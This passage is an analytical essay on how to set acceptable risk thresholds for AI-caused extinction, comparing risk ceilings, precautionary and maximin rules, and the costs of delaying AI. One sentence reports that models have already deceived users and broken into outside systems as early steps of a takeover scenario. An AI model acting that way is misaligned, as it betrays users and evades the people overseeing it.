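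Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, used expected deaths to criticise the safety studies for the collider in New York. One group of physicists had put the chance of destroying the Earth below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten planned years, and called that limit "safe and stringent". With six billion people then alive, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Another group at first wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000, which allows 600,000 expected deaths, left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

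He was criticising the limits and did not claim that the collider was dangerous. The physicists had shown only that the risk was below a certain limit, and it may well have been zero. They also had theoretical reasons to rule the disaster out. But he held that anyone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is that high.

Kent suggested several ways to choose a better limit, and said the risk should be well below whichever figure one adopts:

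| Reasoning | Limit on the risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one expected death among six billion people | 1.6 in 10 billion |
| Consistency with British rules on radioactive waste, which tolerate a one in a million yearly risk of killing about five people | 1 in 10¹⁵ per year |
| The same rules, counting future generations | 1 in 10²² per year |

For the last row, he assumed that ten billion people would be alive on Earth at any time for another billion years, and that each would live for a century. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number alive at once.

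The second limit is ten million times stricter than Stuart Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million a year. Russell defends his figure by comparing it with the risk from asteroids, and physicists at both colliders had discussed a similar "asteroid test". Kent rejected that test because an existing danger doesn't excuse adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year, for example, couldn't defend itself by pointing to the number who die naturally.

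None of these limits is zero, but the lowest would be almost impossible to verify. A companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error in a safety argument "far from negligible" when the whole world is at stake. The lowest limit would therefore, in effect, ban a new technology.

Kent anticipated the complaint that his limits were "impossibly Utopian". He replied that more research before the collider started could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper bounds on its risk. He agreed that people would have to reconsider such a policy if nobody could apply it consistently, but he wanted to see specific examples first.

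### What the death count leaves out

Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, more than the 820,000 expected deaths from a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction. People accept the accidents because cars are useful. An optimist can therefore argue that nobody can judge a technology by its expected deaths without also counting the lives it would save. If AI would save 82 million lives, the expected deaths would equal the lives saved at an extinction risk of 1%.

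Kent partly conceded this. His example of 120 certain deaths already accounts for the collider's benefits, since he was asking what people would accept in return for them. But he allowed that a full cost-benefit analysis might show that his stricter limits go too far, because basic science has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. The concession matters more for AI, because its developers promise cures and wealth as well as knowledge.

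A pessimist can answer that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Counting only deaths, a disaster that kills everyone is about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people. Someone who thinks it is far worse must care about the future generations who would never exist, and if 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, curing today's diseases matters very little by comparison. But if AI would also prevent some other extinction, such as one caused by an engineered virus, it would save the same future generations. Counting them makes extinction more important than everything else, but it doesn't determine whether building AI makes extinction more likely.

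The size of the loss therefore supports a low risk ceiling, or a benefit-risk standard that gives extinction a very large weight.

### Taking the same risk repeatedly

If each AI system has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster among *n* systems is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per system, that chance is about 39% for 50 systems.

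The physicists who called their limit safe and stringent overlooked this. They also wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but at their limit of 2 in 100 million per decade, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call a loss *ruin* if nobody can recover from it. They argue that a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin may look acceptable once, but whatever justified taking it the first time will justify taking it again. After 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable" and stop weighing it against benefits.

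Taleb and colleagues would apply their rule only to harm that can spread through the whole world. An objector might point out that people risk death whenever they cross a road, but they reply that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else and may even teach others to be careful. They think a small number of nuclear power stations needs only ordinary risk management, but genetically modified crops need severe limits because they can breed with wild plants.

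Many biologists would dispute that classification. Farmers have grown modified crops commercially since 1996 without a global disaster, which Taleb and colleagues would compare to surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette. They are right that a short record proves little by itself, since 30 years without a disaster are consistent with a yearly risk of almost 10%. But biologists have other reasons to think no mechanism for global ruin exists. We can't learn from arithmetic about ruin which technologies threaten it, so a pessimist still has to explain how AI could kill everyone.

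The formula also assumes that the risk doesn't fall, which may be false for AI. If the first system carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however many systems people build. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect developers to correct faults between versions, which could produce such a decline. Pessimists expect the risk to rise as systems become more capable.

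The other assumption is that the systems' risks are independent. Suppose instead that every developer relies on the same theory, which has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, any system built on it will certainly cause a disaster. The total risk from 50 systems is then still 1%, because either all of them cause a disaster or none do.

A risk can also be repeated because many people have access to a technology. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity, which a superintelligence might help people discover. If a million people had such a recipe, and each had a one in a million chance of using it in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that somebody used it that year. Nielsen thinks some people would try. He cites a historian who says the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, some of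 whose leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse, made enough sarin to kill millions.

He accepts that fixing problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, but finds that approach much harder to defend if such a recipe exists. He also thinks that making one AI refuse dangerous requests does little good if someone else can cheaply build another that complies.

If the risks accumulate, a regulator has to set a limit on the total and divide it among the systems, as aircraft regulators divide their target among 100 failure conditions. To keep the total risk from 50 systems below 1 in 10,000, each system's risk must be no more than about 2 in a million.

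### Never betting everything

The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion from the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for sizing bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1,000 and can bet double or nothing on one coin flip a day, which she guesses right 75% of the time. Every dollar she bets returns $1.50 on average. If she bets everything each day for five days, she ends with about $7,600 on average, but she has a 76% chance of ending with nothing and only a 24% chance of ending with $32,000. Under the Kelly criterion, she would bet half her money each day. Her money would then grow fastest in the long run, and she would always have some left to bet.

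Alexander thinks most technologies are excellent bets, and that opponents of nuclear power did great harm by holding it back. A technology that might kill everyone is different because it puts everything the world has at risk, while a reactor accident would destroy only a small part. If people took ten gambles that each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, their chance of surviving all ten would be one in 1,024.

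Kelly's rule assumes that the gambler can bet again with her winnings, so it fits a long series of risky technologies better than a single decision about superintelligence. It is also stricter than Alexander wants. For a double-or-nothing bet with a probability *p* of winning, the rule is to bet a fraction 2*p* − 1 of one's money. That fraction is 100% only if *p* is 1, so someone following the rule would not stake everything even if the chance of losing were one in a trillion.

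Alexander doesn't go that far. He says the first vaccination had a tiny chance of creating a germ that killed everyone, but he doesn't think people should have refused it. He also finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries to build AI and eventually dies of something else. His argument therefore supports a very low risk ceiling, but we can't derive a specific level from it.

### Getting closer to perfect

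Each step towards a very low ceiling on risk might be harder than the last. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, call this the *Perfection Barrier* and illustrate it with darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target at all, and hitting the innermost tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage requires no such precision, so they expect AI's power to do harm to grow faster than anyone's ability to prevent it.

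Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle whose conclusion few pessimists would welcome. If a serious AI failure is certain, safety measures that postpone it will make it worse, because AI will be more powerful by then. Similarly, giving chalk to a climber who is certain to fall helps her get higher, so she falls further. In a footnote they accept that if there is a maximum amount of damage, the argument applies only until a failure would cause that much. Extinction is close to such a maximum, though they mention worse fates, such as an AI that enslaves people for ever. The argument also does not hold if good safety work can prevent the failure.

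Unlike the darts, Nate Soares's random circuit is easy to make reliable, because independent repetition is enough. Reliability is harder to achieve when each improvement requires finding and removing a different flaw. AI safeguards may behave more like the darts, because an AI that defeats one safeguard might use the same method on the others.

### Treating extinction as an infinite loss

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so any positive probability of ruin carries infinite expected harm. On this argument, the size of the loss does lead to a standard that allows no possible route to failure. The standard would forbid a treatment that cures every disease but has a one in 10³⁰ chance of causing extinction, because the treatment's benefits are finite and its expected harm is infinite.

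It is doubtful that the loss is infinite. Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives is finite because the Earth won't remain habitable for ever. People might spread to other planets and survive much longer, but nobody knows whether they could survive for ever.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance that building AI causes it makes the expected loss of building AI infinite. But refusing to build AI also has an infinite expected loss if it leaves any chance of an extinction that AI would have prevented. Comparing expected losses then can't rank the two options.

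The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection in 2002 against the principle that a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. The precaution might also cause a catastrophe, so the same principle would require people to avoid it. Manson compared this to a well-known problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because heaven would be an infinite reward. The problem is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe in order to get the reward.

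The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a broader objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids both regulating a technology and leaving it alone, because each creates risks. In his view, people think the principle gives them guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. That is a good reply when the harm from regulation is limited to lost money, jobs or even many lives, since none of these is global ruin. It doesn't answer Manson, because in his objection both regulating and not regulating risk ruin.

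Someone who still wants to treat extinction as an infinite loss could compare the probability of extinction with and without AI. Suppose building AI carries a 1% risk, while other dangers carry a 3% risk over the century. If AI would cut the other risk to 1%, the total would be about 2%, so building is safer. If AI would cut the other risk only to 2.5%, the total would be about 3.5%, so not building is safer. But this comparison ignores every benefit except survival. It would favor giving up all medicine to lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, which few people would accept.

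### When the worst outcome should decide

The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them. But a person who always followed it wouldn't cross a road to collect a prize, because they could be killed on the way.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting an idea from John Rawls, proposed in 2006 that people should use the rule only when four conditions hold:

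- They don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to distrust their estimates.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that caution guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Extinction is unacceptable, and estimates of the risk from AI vary so widely that people have good reason to distrust them. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster can reject AI without maximin. The condition that people care little about gains beyond the cautious outcome is much harder to satisfy, because a patient whom AI might cure cares a great deal about them. Caution doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a world without advanced AI still has nuclear weapons. Mirror bacteria fit the conditions better, because most people would lose little if nobody ever made them.

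Several philosophers have tried to define "realistic". Hopster reports that Henry Shue calls the condition an "anti-paranoia requirement", and that others suggest a minimum probability. Such a minimum is hard to apply when nobody knows the probabilities. A more practical test is whether someone can describe how the disaster would happen without contradicting what scientists know. Models have already deceived their users and broken into outside systems, so the early steps of the pessimists' story are realistic. The later steps depend on abilities no system has shown.

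*There is no core to precaution* denies that any single rule can capture what careful people do, and offers navigators' varied precautions as a better guide than Gardiner's principle. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. It bases this on risk aversion, which people can have even when they know the exact probabilities. For example, a cautious person might square the probability of a good outcome before weighing it. A 99% chance of success then counts as about 98%, and the 1% chance of disaster counts as about 2%. A large enough benefit can still justify the risk.

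### The dismal theorem

Economists ran into a similar infinity when they studied climate change. Suppose the probability of a disaster that kills two people is 1/2, of one that kills four is 1/4, of one that kills eight is 1/8, and so on. Each size adds one expected death, so if there is no largest size, the expected death toll is infinite, even though the biggest disasters are extremely rare. If the probabilities instead fall faster, to 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the expected death toll is exactly one. Statisticians call distributions in which the probability of extreme events falls slowly *fat-tailed*.

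In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and he showed that this uncertainty can produce a fat tail of extreme warming. In his model, each further loss of income does more harm than the last, and the harm grows without limit as income approaches zero. Together these assumptions make the expected value of protecting the future infinite, so the present generation should be willing to give up almost everything to protect it.

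William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem needs both assumptions. If extreme outcomes are rare enough, or if the harm has a limit, the expected loss is no longer infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. He added that people don't treat extinction as infinitely bad, since they don't spend all their resources on removing tiny risks of it.

Weitzman also considered putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but warned that the answer then depends heavily on the value chosen. In the example of doubling disasters, capping deaths at the world population of 8.2 billion reduces the expected number from infinity to about 34. Nordhaus removed the infinity, but about half of those expected deaths still come from disasters with a combined probability below one in 100,000, so an analyst who ignored very unlikely events would leave them out.

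### Invented probabilities

An optimist can reply that all these calculations use invented numbers. Dean Ball admitted making up his 0.01%. Kent tells an older story about Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Some physicists had worried that the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but that the calculated risk was slightly lower. No known calculation gives such a figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

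*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* says that AI may raise problems where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. It describes the temptation to eliminate the worst case in such situations, but warns of serious problems with doing so.

The complaint about invented numbers is fair, but not knowing the size of a risk is no reason to assume that it is small. Someone who finds an unlabelled bottle doesn't know the chance that it contains poison, and that is a reason not to drink from it. Taleb and colleagues go further and argue that more uncertainty should make people more cautious. The bridge beam is an example, since it was far more likely to fail when its strength and load were more variable. But pessimists who can't estimate the danger aren't entitled to assume that it is high.

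Does the decision depend on the exact probability? A blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book rejected its near-certainty of doom and put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that people will build superintelligence, a 30% chance that present methods won't align it, a 30% chance that researchers then won't find a better method, and an 80% chance that such an AI could defeat humanity. His total also implies a 40% chance that no near-disaster will make people stop in time.

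He considered himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject. He still called a risk of one in 40 insane, and compared the world to passengers in a car driven by a ten-year-old. But he argued for more research and other measures to reduce the risk, rather than treating a ban as the only hope.

One reader objected that errors in such estimates tend to go in the same direction. Small errors can then nearly triple the total, which rises to about 7% if both of the 30% figures should be 50%.

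If every bad outcome meant extinction, a 2.6% risk would mean 213 million expected deaths, and Ball's 0.01% would mean 820,000. Both are far above Kent's limits, so a regulator using those limits wouldn't need to decide which estimate is right. Under a benefit-risk standard, the difference between them could determine whether AI goes ahead.

### As low as reasonably practicable

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* tries to fit extinction into ordinary safety engineering. According to the paper, if a model has even a negligible chance of causing extinction, the severity "would appear to be infinite". To deal with this, the paper proposes the British "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, under which a safety measure can be omitted only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

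Weighing a precaution's cost against the harm it prevents doesn't work if the loss is infinite, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. If the loss is finite, the test works but is very demanding. Suppose a precaution lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. On average it saves 8,200 lives, worth £16.4 billion at the £2 million per life used in the reactor example. If inspectors again required spending of up to ten times the benefit, the developer would have to take the precaution at any cost up to £164 billion. Few safeguards cost that much, so the rule would force developers to adopt nearly everything that might help, including long delays.

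The rule also has a serious gap, because it could let a developer go ahead with a model that carries a 5% risk of extinction if nobody knows a practicable way to reduce that risk. For British reactors, the basic safety level guards against this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* leaves the decision to accept the remaining risk to a "risk owner", which for AI would usually be the developer. A developer can reasonably risk its own money, but it has no comparable right to accept a risk of extinction for eight billion people who haven't agreed to it.

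## What is lost by waiting under each standard?

The objection's fourth premise is that a ban on AI would do more harm than it prevents. Refusing a useful technology can kill people, just as permitting a dangerous one can. But the victims of a refusal are harder to count, because nobody can identify the patients an uninvented drug would have saved. Economists have tried to count such victims for American drug approval and the closure of Japan's nuclear reactors.

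### The drugs that never appeared

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had gained from the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs work. By his count, companies introduced an average of 44 drugs with a new active ingredient each year in the four years up to 1962, and 17 a year in the next four.

Having fewer drugs could still be an improvement if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman measured *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price. A patient who would pay $30 for a drug that costs $10 gains $20, but misses out on that gain if the drug never reaches the market. A patient who buys a useless drug for $10 wastes the money.

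Suppose companies would have introduced 40 drugs in a year, but the law allows only 16, all effective. Each effective drug gives patients a surplus of $10 million, and each useless one wastes $10 million. If four of the 40 were useless, the law blocks 20 effective drugs and four useless ones, so patients lose $200 million and save $40 million. If 20 were useless, it blocks four effective drugs and 20 useless ones, so patients lose $40 million and save $200 million.

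Peltzman also used experts' ratings of drugs in his estimates. He concluded that the benefits lost on effective drugs were much greater than the waste avoided on ineffective ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, put the loss from preventable illness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year. It also reported his finding that ineffective drugs were as common as before.

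Other researchers disputed the study. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal, and an essay on the Cato Institute's website describes policy experts' "exceedingly chilly reception" of such research. New drugs might have become rarer anyway, because chemists had already made the easy discoveries. The sudden fall after 1962 supports Peltzman, but later economists wanted better evidence, so they made comparisons with British companies, which worked under different rules. Development certainly slowed. According to a Cato Institute journal article, a new drug took most of a decade to develop by 1976, compared with a couple of years in the early 1960s.

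Peltzman's study is less informative about catastrophes. The FDA already reviewed new drugs for safety before 1962, so he was mainly estimating the cost of requiring proof that drugs work. We also can't tell from eight years of sales data how many rare disasters a stricter agency prevents.

O'Sullivan and Thierer give more dramatic figures in their Communications of the ACM essay. They say that the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, led to up to 15,000 deaths in the 1980s. They also cite a model in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars causes 15,500 deaths and a 25% delay causes 112,400. The misoprostol figure relies on hindsight, since we now know the drug works. The car figures assume that driverless cars will be much safer than human drivers, which is part of what a regulator would want to check.

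### Japan's closed reactors

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) treated the price increase as a natural experiment, because its cause was unrelated to people's health. They found that households used less energy and that more people died in very cold weather.

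Neidell and colleagues concluded that higher electricity prices caused more deaths than the accident did. In a research brief, they put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If their results hold for the whole country, higher prices would have caused more deaths than that within four years. Extrapolating to the whole country is a weak point, and the abstract of a revised version of the study no longer makes the comparison. But the estimate counts only deaths linked to prices, so it leaves out any from the extra air pollution.

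The comparison also probably understates the case against the closure, because shutting the other reactors could only prevent deaths from future accidents. If the closure caused 1,362 deaths every four years, and another accident would kill the same number, the closure had to prevent one such accident every four years just to offset those deaths. That seems very unlikely. Most of the accident's own victims died because of another precaution, the evacuation.

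### A break-even point for delaying AI

A similar calculation shows when a delay to AI would be worth its cost. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 60 million a year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 30 million lives. If AI might instead kill all 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

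30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points.

A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 3.7 points, for example from 10% to 6.3%. The answer depends heavily on what AI would achieve and on whom we count:

| What is counted | Reduction in risk that justifies one year | Reduction that justifies ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, if AI would prevent 10% of them | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |
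| Deaths, if AI would prevent half | 0.37 points | 3.7 points |
| Deaths, if AI would prevent all | 0.73 points | 7.3 points |
| Years of life, if AI would prevent half of deaths and give each person saved ten more years | 0.09 points | 0.9 points |
| All lives, including 10¹⁷ future people | 0.00000003 points | 0.0000003 points |

The fourth row is lower than the second because it counts years of life instead of deaths, and most people who die in a given year are old. Extinction is assumed to take 40 years from the average person, four times as many as a death during the delay. If AI could make old people young again and keep them alive for centuries, a person would lose about the same number of years either way, and the threshold would rise back to the level in the second row.

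The last row uses Adrian Kent's estimate of how many people could live on Earth in the future. If they count as much as people alive today, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth as many lives as would be lost over 33 million years of delay. Bostrom made an argument of this kind in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". In his 2026 paper, he summarises it as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

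### The price of "an extra year or two"

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Developers would use the time for alignment research. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he calls current models a gold mine for such research.

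Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own account a delay would do serious harm. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a two-year delay would result in 60 million more deaths and would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.73 percentage points to make up for them. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the delay if it removes more than about a fourteenth of that risk. For the blogger who estimated 2.6%, it would have to remove more than a quarter.

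At Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01%, even a delay that removed the risk completely would save only 820,000 lives on average. AI would save that many in ten days, so anyone who sincerely holds such a low estimate has good reason to oppose a year's delay. People who disagree about Amodei's proposal may therefore agree on the value of caution and differ only on how large the danger is.

Amodei's proposal would probably result in fewer than 60 million lost lives. He doesn't want companies to stop training models, and he says progress would still seem fast. Existing systems would stay available, and some benefits would arrive on time.

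The delay might also be too short. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that people can never reduce the risks to "precisely zero" but can make them very small. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland wants an immediate pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the delay lasted ten years, it would have to lower the risk by 3.7 points.

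These calculations assume that waiting makes AI safer, which it may not. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong:

- Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or to the military.
- Faster chips and better algorithms could pile up during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when it ends.
- A temporary pause could gradually become permanent.

If development simply moved abroad, people might still receive AI's benefits on time, but they would face the same risk or a higher one.

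### How long each standard would wait

To compare the standards, suppose that launching advanced AI today carries a 10% risk of extinction and that research removes a fifth of the remaining risk every year. The risk then falls to 8% after one year and 6.4% after two. As before, each year of waiting results in 30 million deaths. In the table, Stuart Russell's yearly ceiling of one in 100 million is treated as a limit on a single launch, and a careful developer is assumed to spend one year on precautions.

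| Standard | Wait | Extinction risk at launch | Deaths during the wait | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-failure-route | No end | AI never launches | 30 million a year, without end | Everyone AI would have saved |
| Strict ceiling (one in 100 million) | 73 years | Just under 1 in 100 million | 2.2 billion | Mostly people who die waiting, including most of today's adults |
| Loose ceiling (1%) | 11 years | 0.9% | 330 million | Old and sick people during the wait, then everyone |
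| Benefit-risk | 8 years | 1.7% | 240 million | The same groups, with more of the risk on everyone |
| Reasonable care | 1 year | 8% | 30 million | Everyone, with no court left to compensate them |

Under the benefit-risk standard, the regulator waits another year only if doing so is expected to save more than 30 million lives. When the risk is 10%, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points, which saves an expected 164 million lives. After eight years the risk is about 1.7%, and another year would lower it by only a third of a percentage point, saving an expected 28 million lives, so the regulator stops waiting.

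Deaths during the wait and expected deaths from AI total about 380 million under this standard, 400 million under the loose ceiling, 690 million under reasonable care, and 820 million with an immediate launch. The strict ceiling gives 2.2 billion, almost all during the wait. Counting only these deaths, an optimist can fairly say that the strict ceiling is worse than no rule, but the same numbers also support waiting several years.

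Under the no-failure-route standard, the regulator could never approve AI, so the delay would have no end. The risk falls by a fifth each year but never reaches zero. A strict ceiling can have the same effect if research stops making progress. If the risk stopped falling at 2%, for example, AI would never meet even the 1% ceiling. If research instead halved the risk every year, AI would meet Russell's ceiling after 24 years.

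If future generations count, so that extinction means the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, the benefit-risk standard requires waiting 81 years, longer than Russell's ceiling does. But other dangers could also cause extinction during those 81 years. If they carry a risk of 0.1% a year, which AI would remove, waiting another year makes sense only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. The wait then falls to 14 years, with a 0.4% risk at launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the two kinds of risk in a similar way and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, though it calls such estimates very speculative. It also warns that selfish people who want to live to see AI's benefits should accept even higher risks.

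### Now or never

A permanent ban can still mean a loss compared with launching immediately. Bostrom's simplest model compares the two for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds, because medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching now then raises their life expectancy if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

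These figures are break-even points for life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't claim that a gamble at that level would be acceptable. They also come from comparing launching now with never launching, whereas most people who want a delay would launch later, when the risk is lower.

In Bostrom's next model, people choose when to launch. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as AI risk falls by more than the chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. Suppose AI risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by five points. People in the model have a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, so the loss from waiting is about 1.25 points, and they should wait. Once the risk falls to about 19%, another year lowers it by 1.9 points, but the loss is about two points, so they should launch.

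*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for people who value each year of life equally:

| How fast AI risk falls | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

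The best wait is shorter when progress on safety is fast, because the risk soon becomes low, and it can also be shorter when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. People who care less about the distant future wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. If they discount the future by 3% a year, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year justifies a wait of 29 years instead of none.

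The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left, but only about 0.7% of people die each year. At the 0.7% rate, a risk that falls by a tenth each year would have to fall to about 7%, instead of 19%, before launching became the better choice. The correction is smaller for delays of decades, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

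Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a complete system to study. He therefore often favours developing AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests usually help in his model because people can launch early if a system passes and wait if it fails. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the risk at launch from 20% to 17%, which is still 17 times the loose ceiling in the earlier table.

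Some critics object to what the analysis leaves out. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent". A commenter on the paper called it a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it as a general argument for speed. A reply defended studying one part of a complicated question at a time. Bostrom says that he considers only people who already exist and that he isn't recommending a policy. Leaving out future generations largely explains why the paper differs from his 2003 paper, whose argument for long delays depended on them.

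People alive today also differ in their interests. Bostrom points out that those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A healthy 20-year-old can wait 15 years and probably still benefit, but a 90-year-old probably can't. A single launch date can't suit both, although many old people would accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren.

### What extra wealth is worth

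AI might also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2023; final version 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In his basic model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing them all. Jones says the 1% figure is invented.

He starts from the value Americans put on a year of life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times the $40,000 the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer they have more to lose, and they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

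How soon that happens depends on the *curvature* of utility, or how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who already has plenty. Economists measure it with a number called γ. If consumption is *c* times today's level, the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, is

- 6 + log *c* when γ = 1
- 7*c* − 1 when γ = 2.

When γ is 1, this value reaches ten only after people have become 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, it reaches ten when people are only 57% richer, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2%. With γ of 2 or more, even infinite wealth would bring only a limited gain in well-being, so it couldn't justify a large risk.

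The result also depends heavily on the size of the risk. If each year of AI carries a 2% risk instead of 1%, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption, and people shouldn't use AI at all for any of these values of γ. At today's American incomes, the break-even risk for a year of 10% growth is 10% divided by six, or about 1.7 percentage points. This is more than four times the 0.37 points for deaths, so a delay that also forgoes 10% growth would have to reduce the risk by much more. Jones notes that poorer people would accept larger risks, because extra income matters more to them.

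Longer lives are the exception to this caution. Jones finds that if AI lowers death rates, people may accept large extinction risks even when γ is high, because they are then risking their lives to gain longer ones, and added years don't lose value as quickly as added money. Bostrom lets added years lose some value, but his central figure for γ is only 0.26. An optimist who wants to justify a 20% risk therefore has a better argument from medicine than from economic growth, but has to show that superintelligence would extend people's lives.

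The basic model leaves out the possibility that research during a pause could reduce the danger. A forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds that possibility. Its original calculations contained an error, and its author reported in August 2025 that the corrected code does recommend pausing in some cases.

Society could also spend money on safety instead of waiting. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at about $10 million, the figure the American government uses. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified even without counting future generations. In an earlier draft, he compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP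 in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At that rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP.

### What narrow tools could supply

A pessimist can reply that the break-even model overstates the harm of waiting, because many of the benefits don't require superintelligence. Tegmark, for example, would keep narrow tools such as AlphaFold legal. If such tools could provide 80% of the medical benefit, each year of delaying superintelligence would lead to six million deaths instead of 30 million. A ten-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

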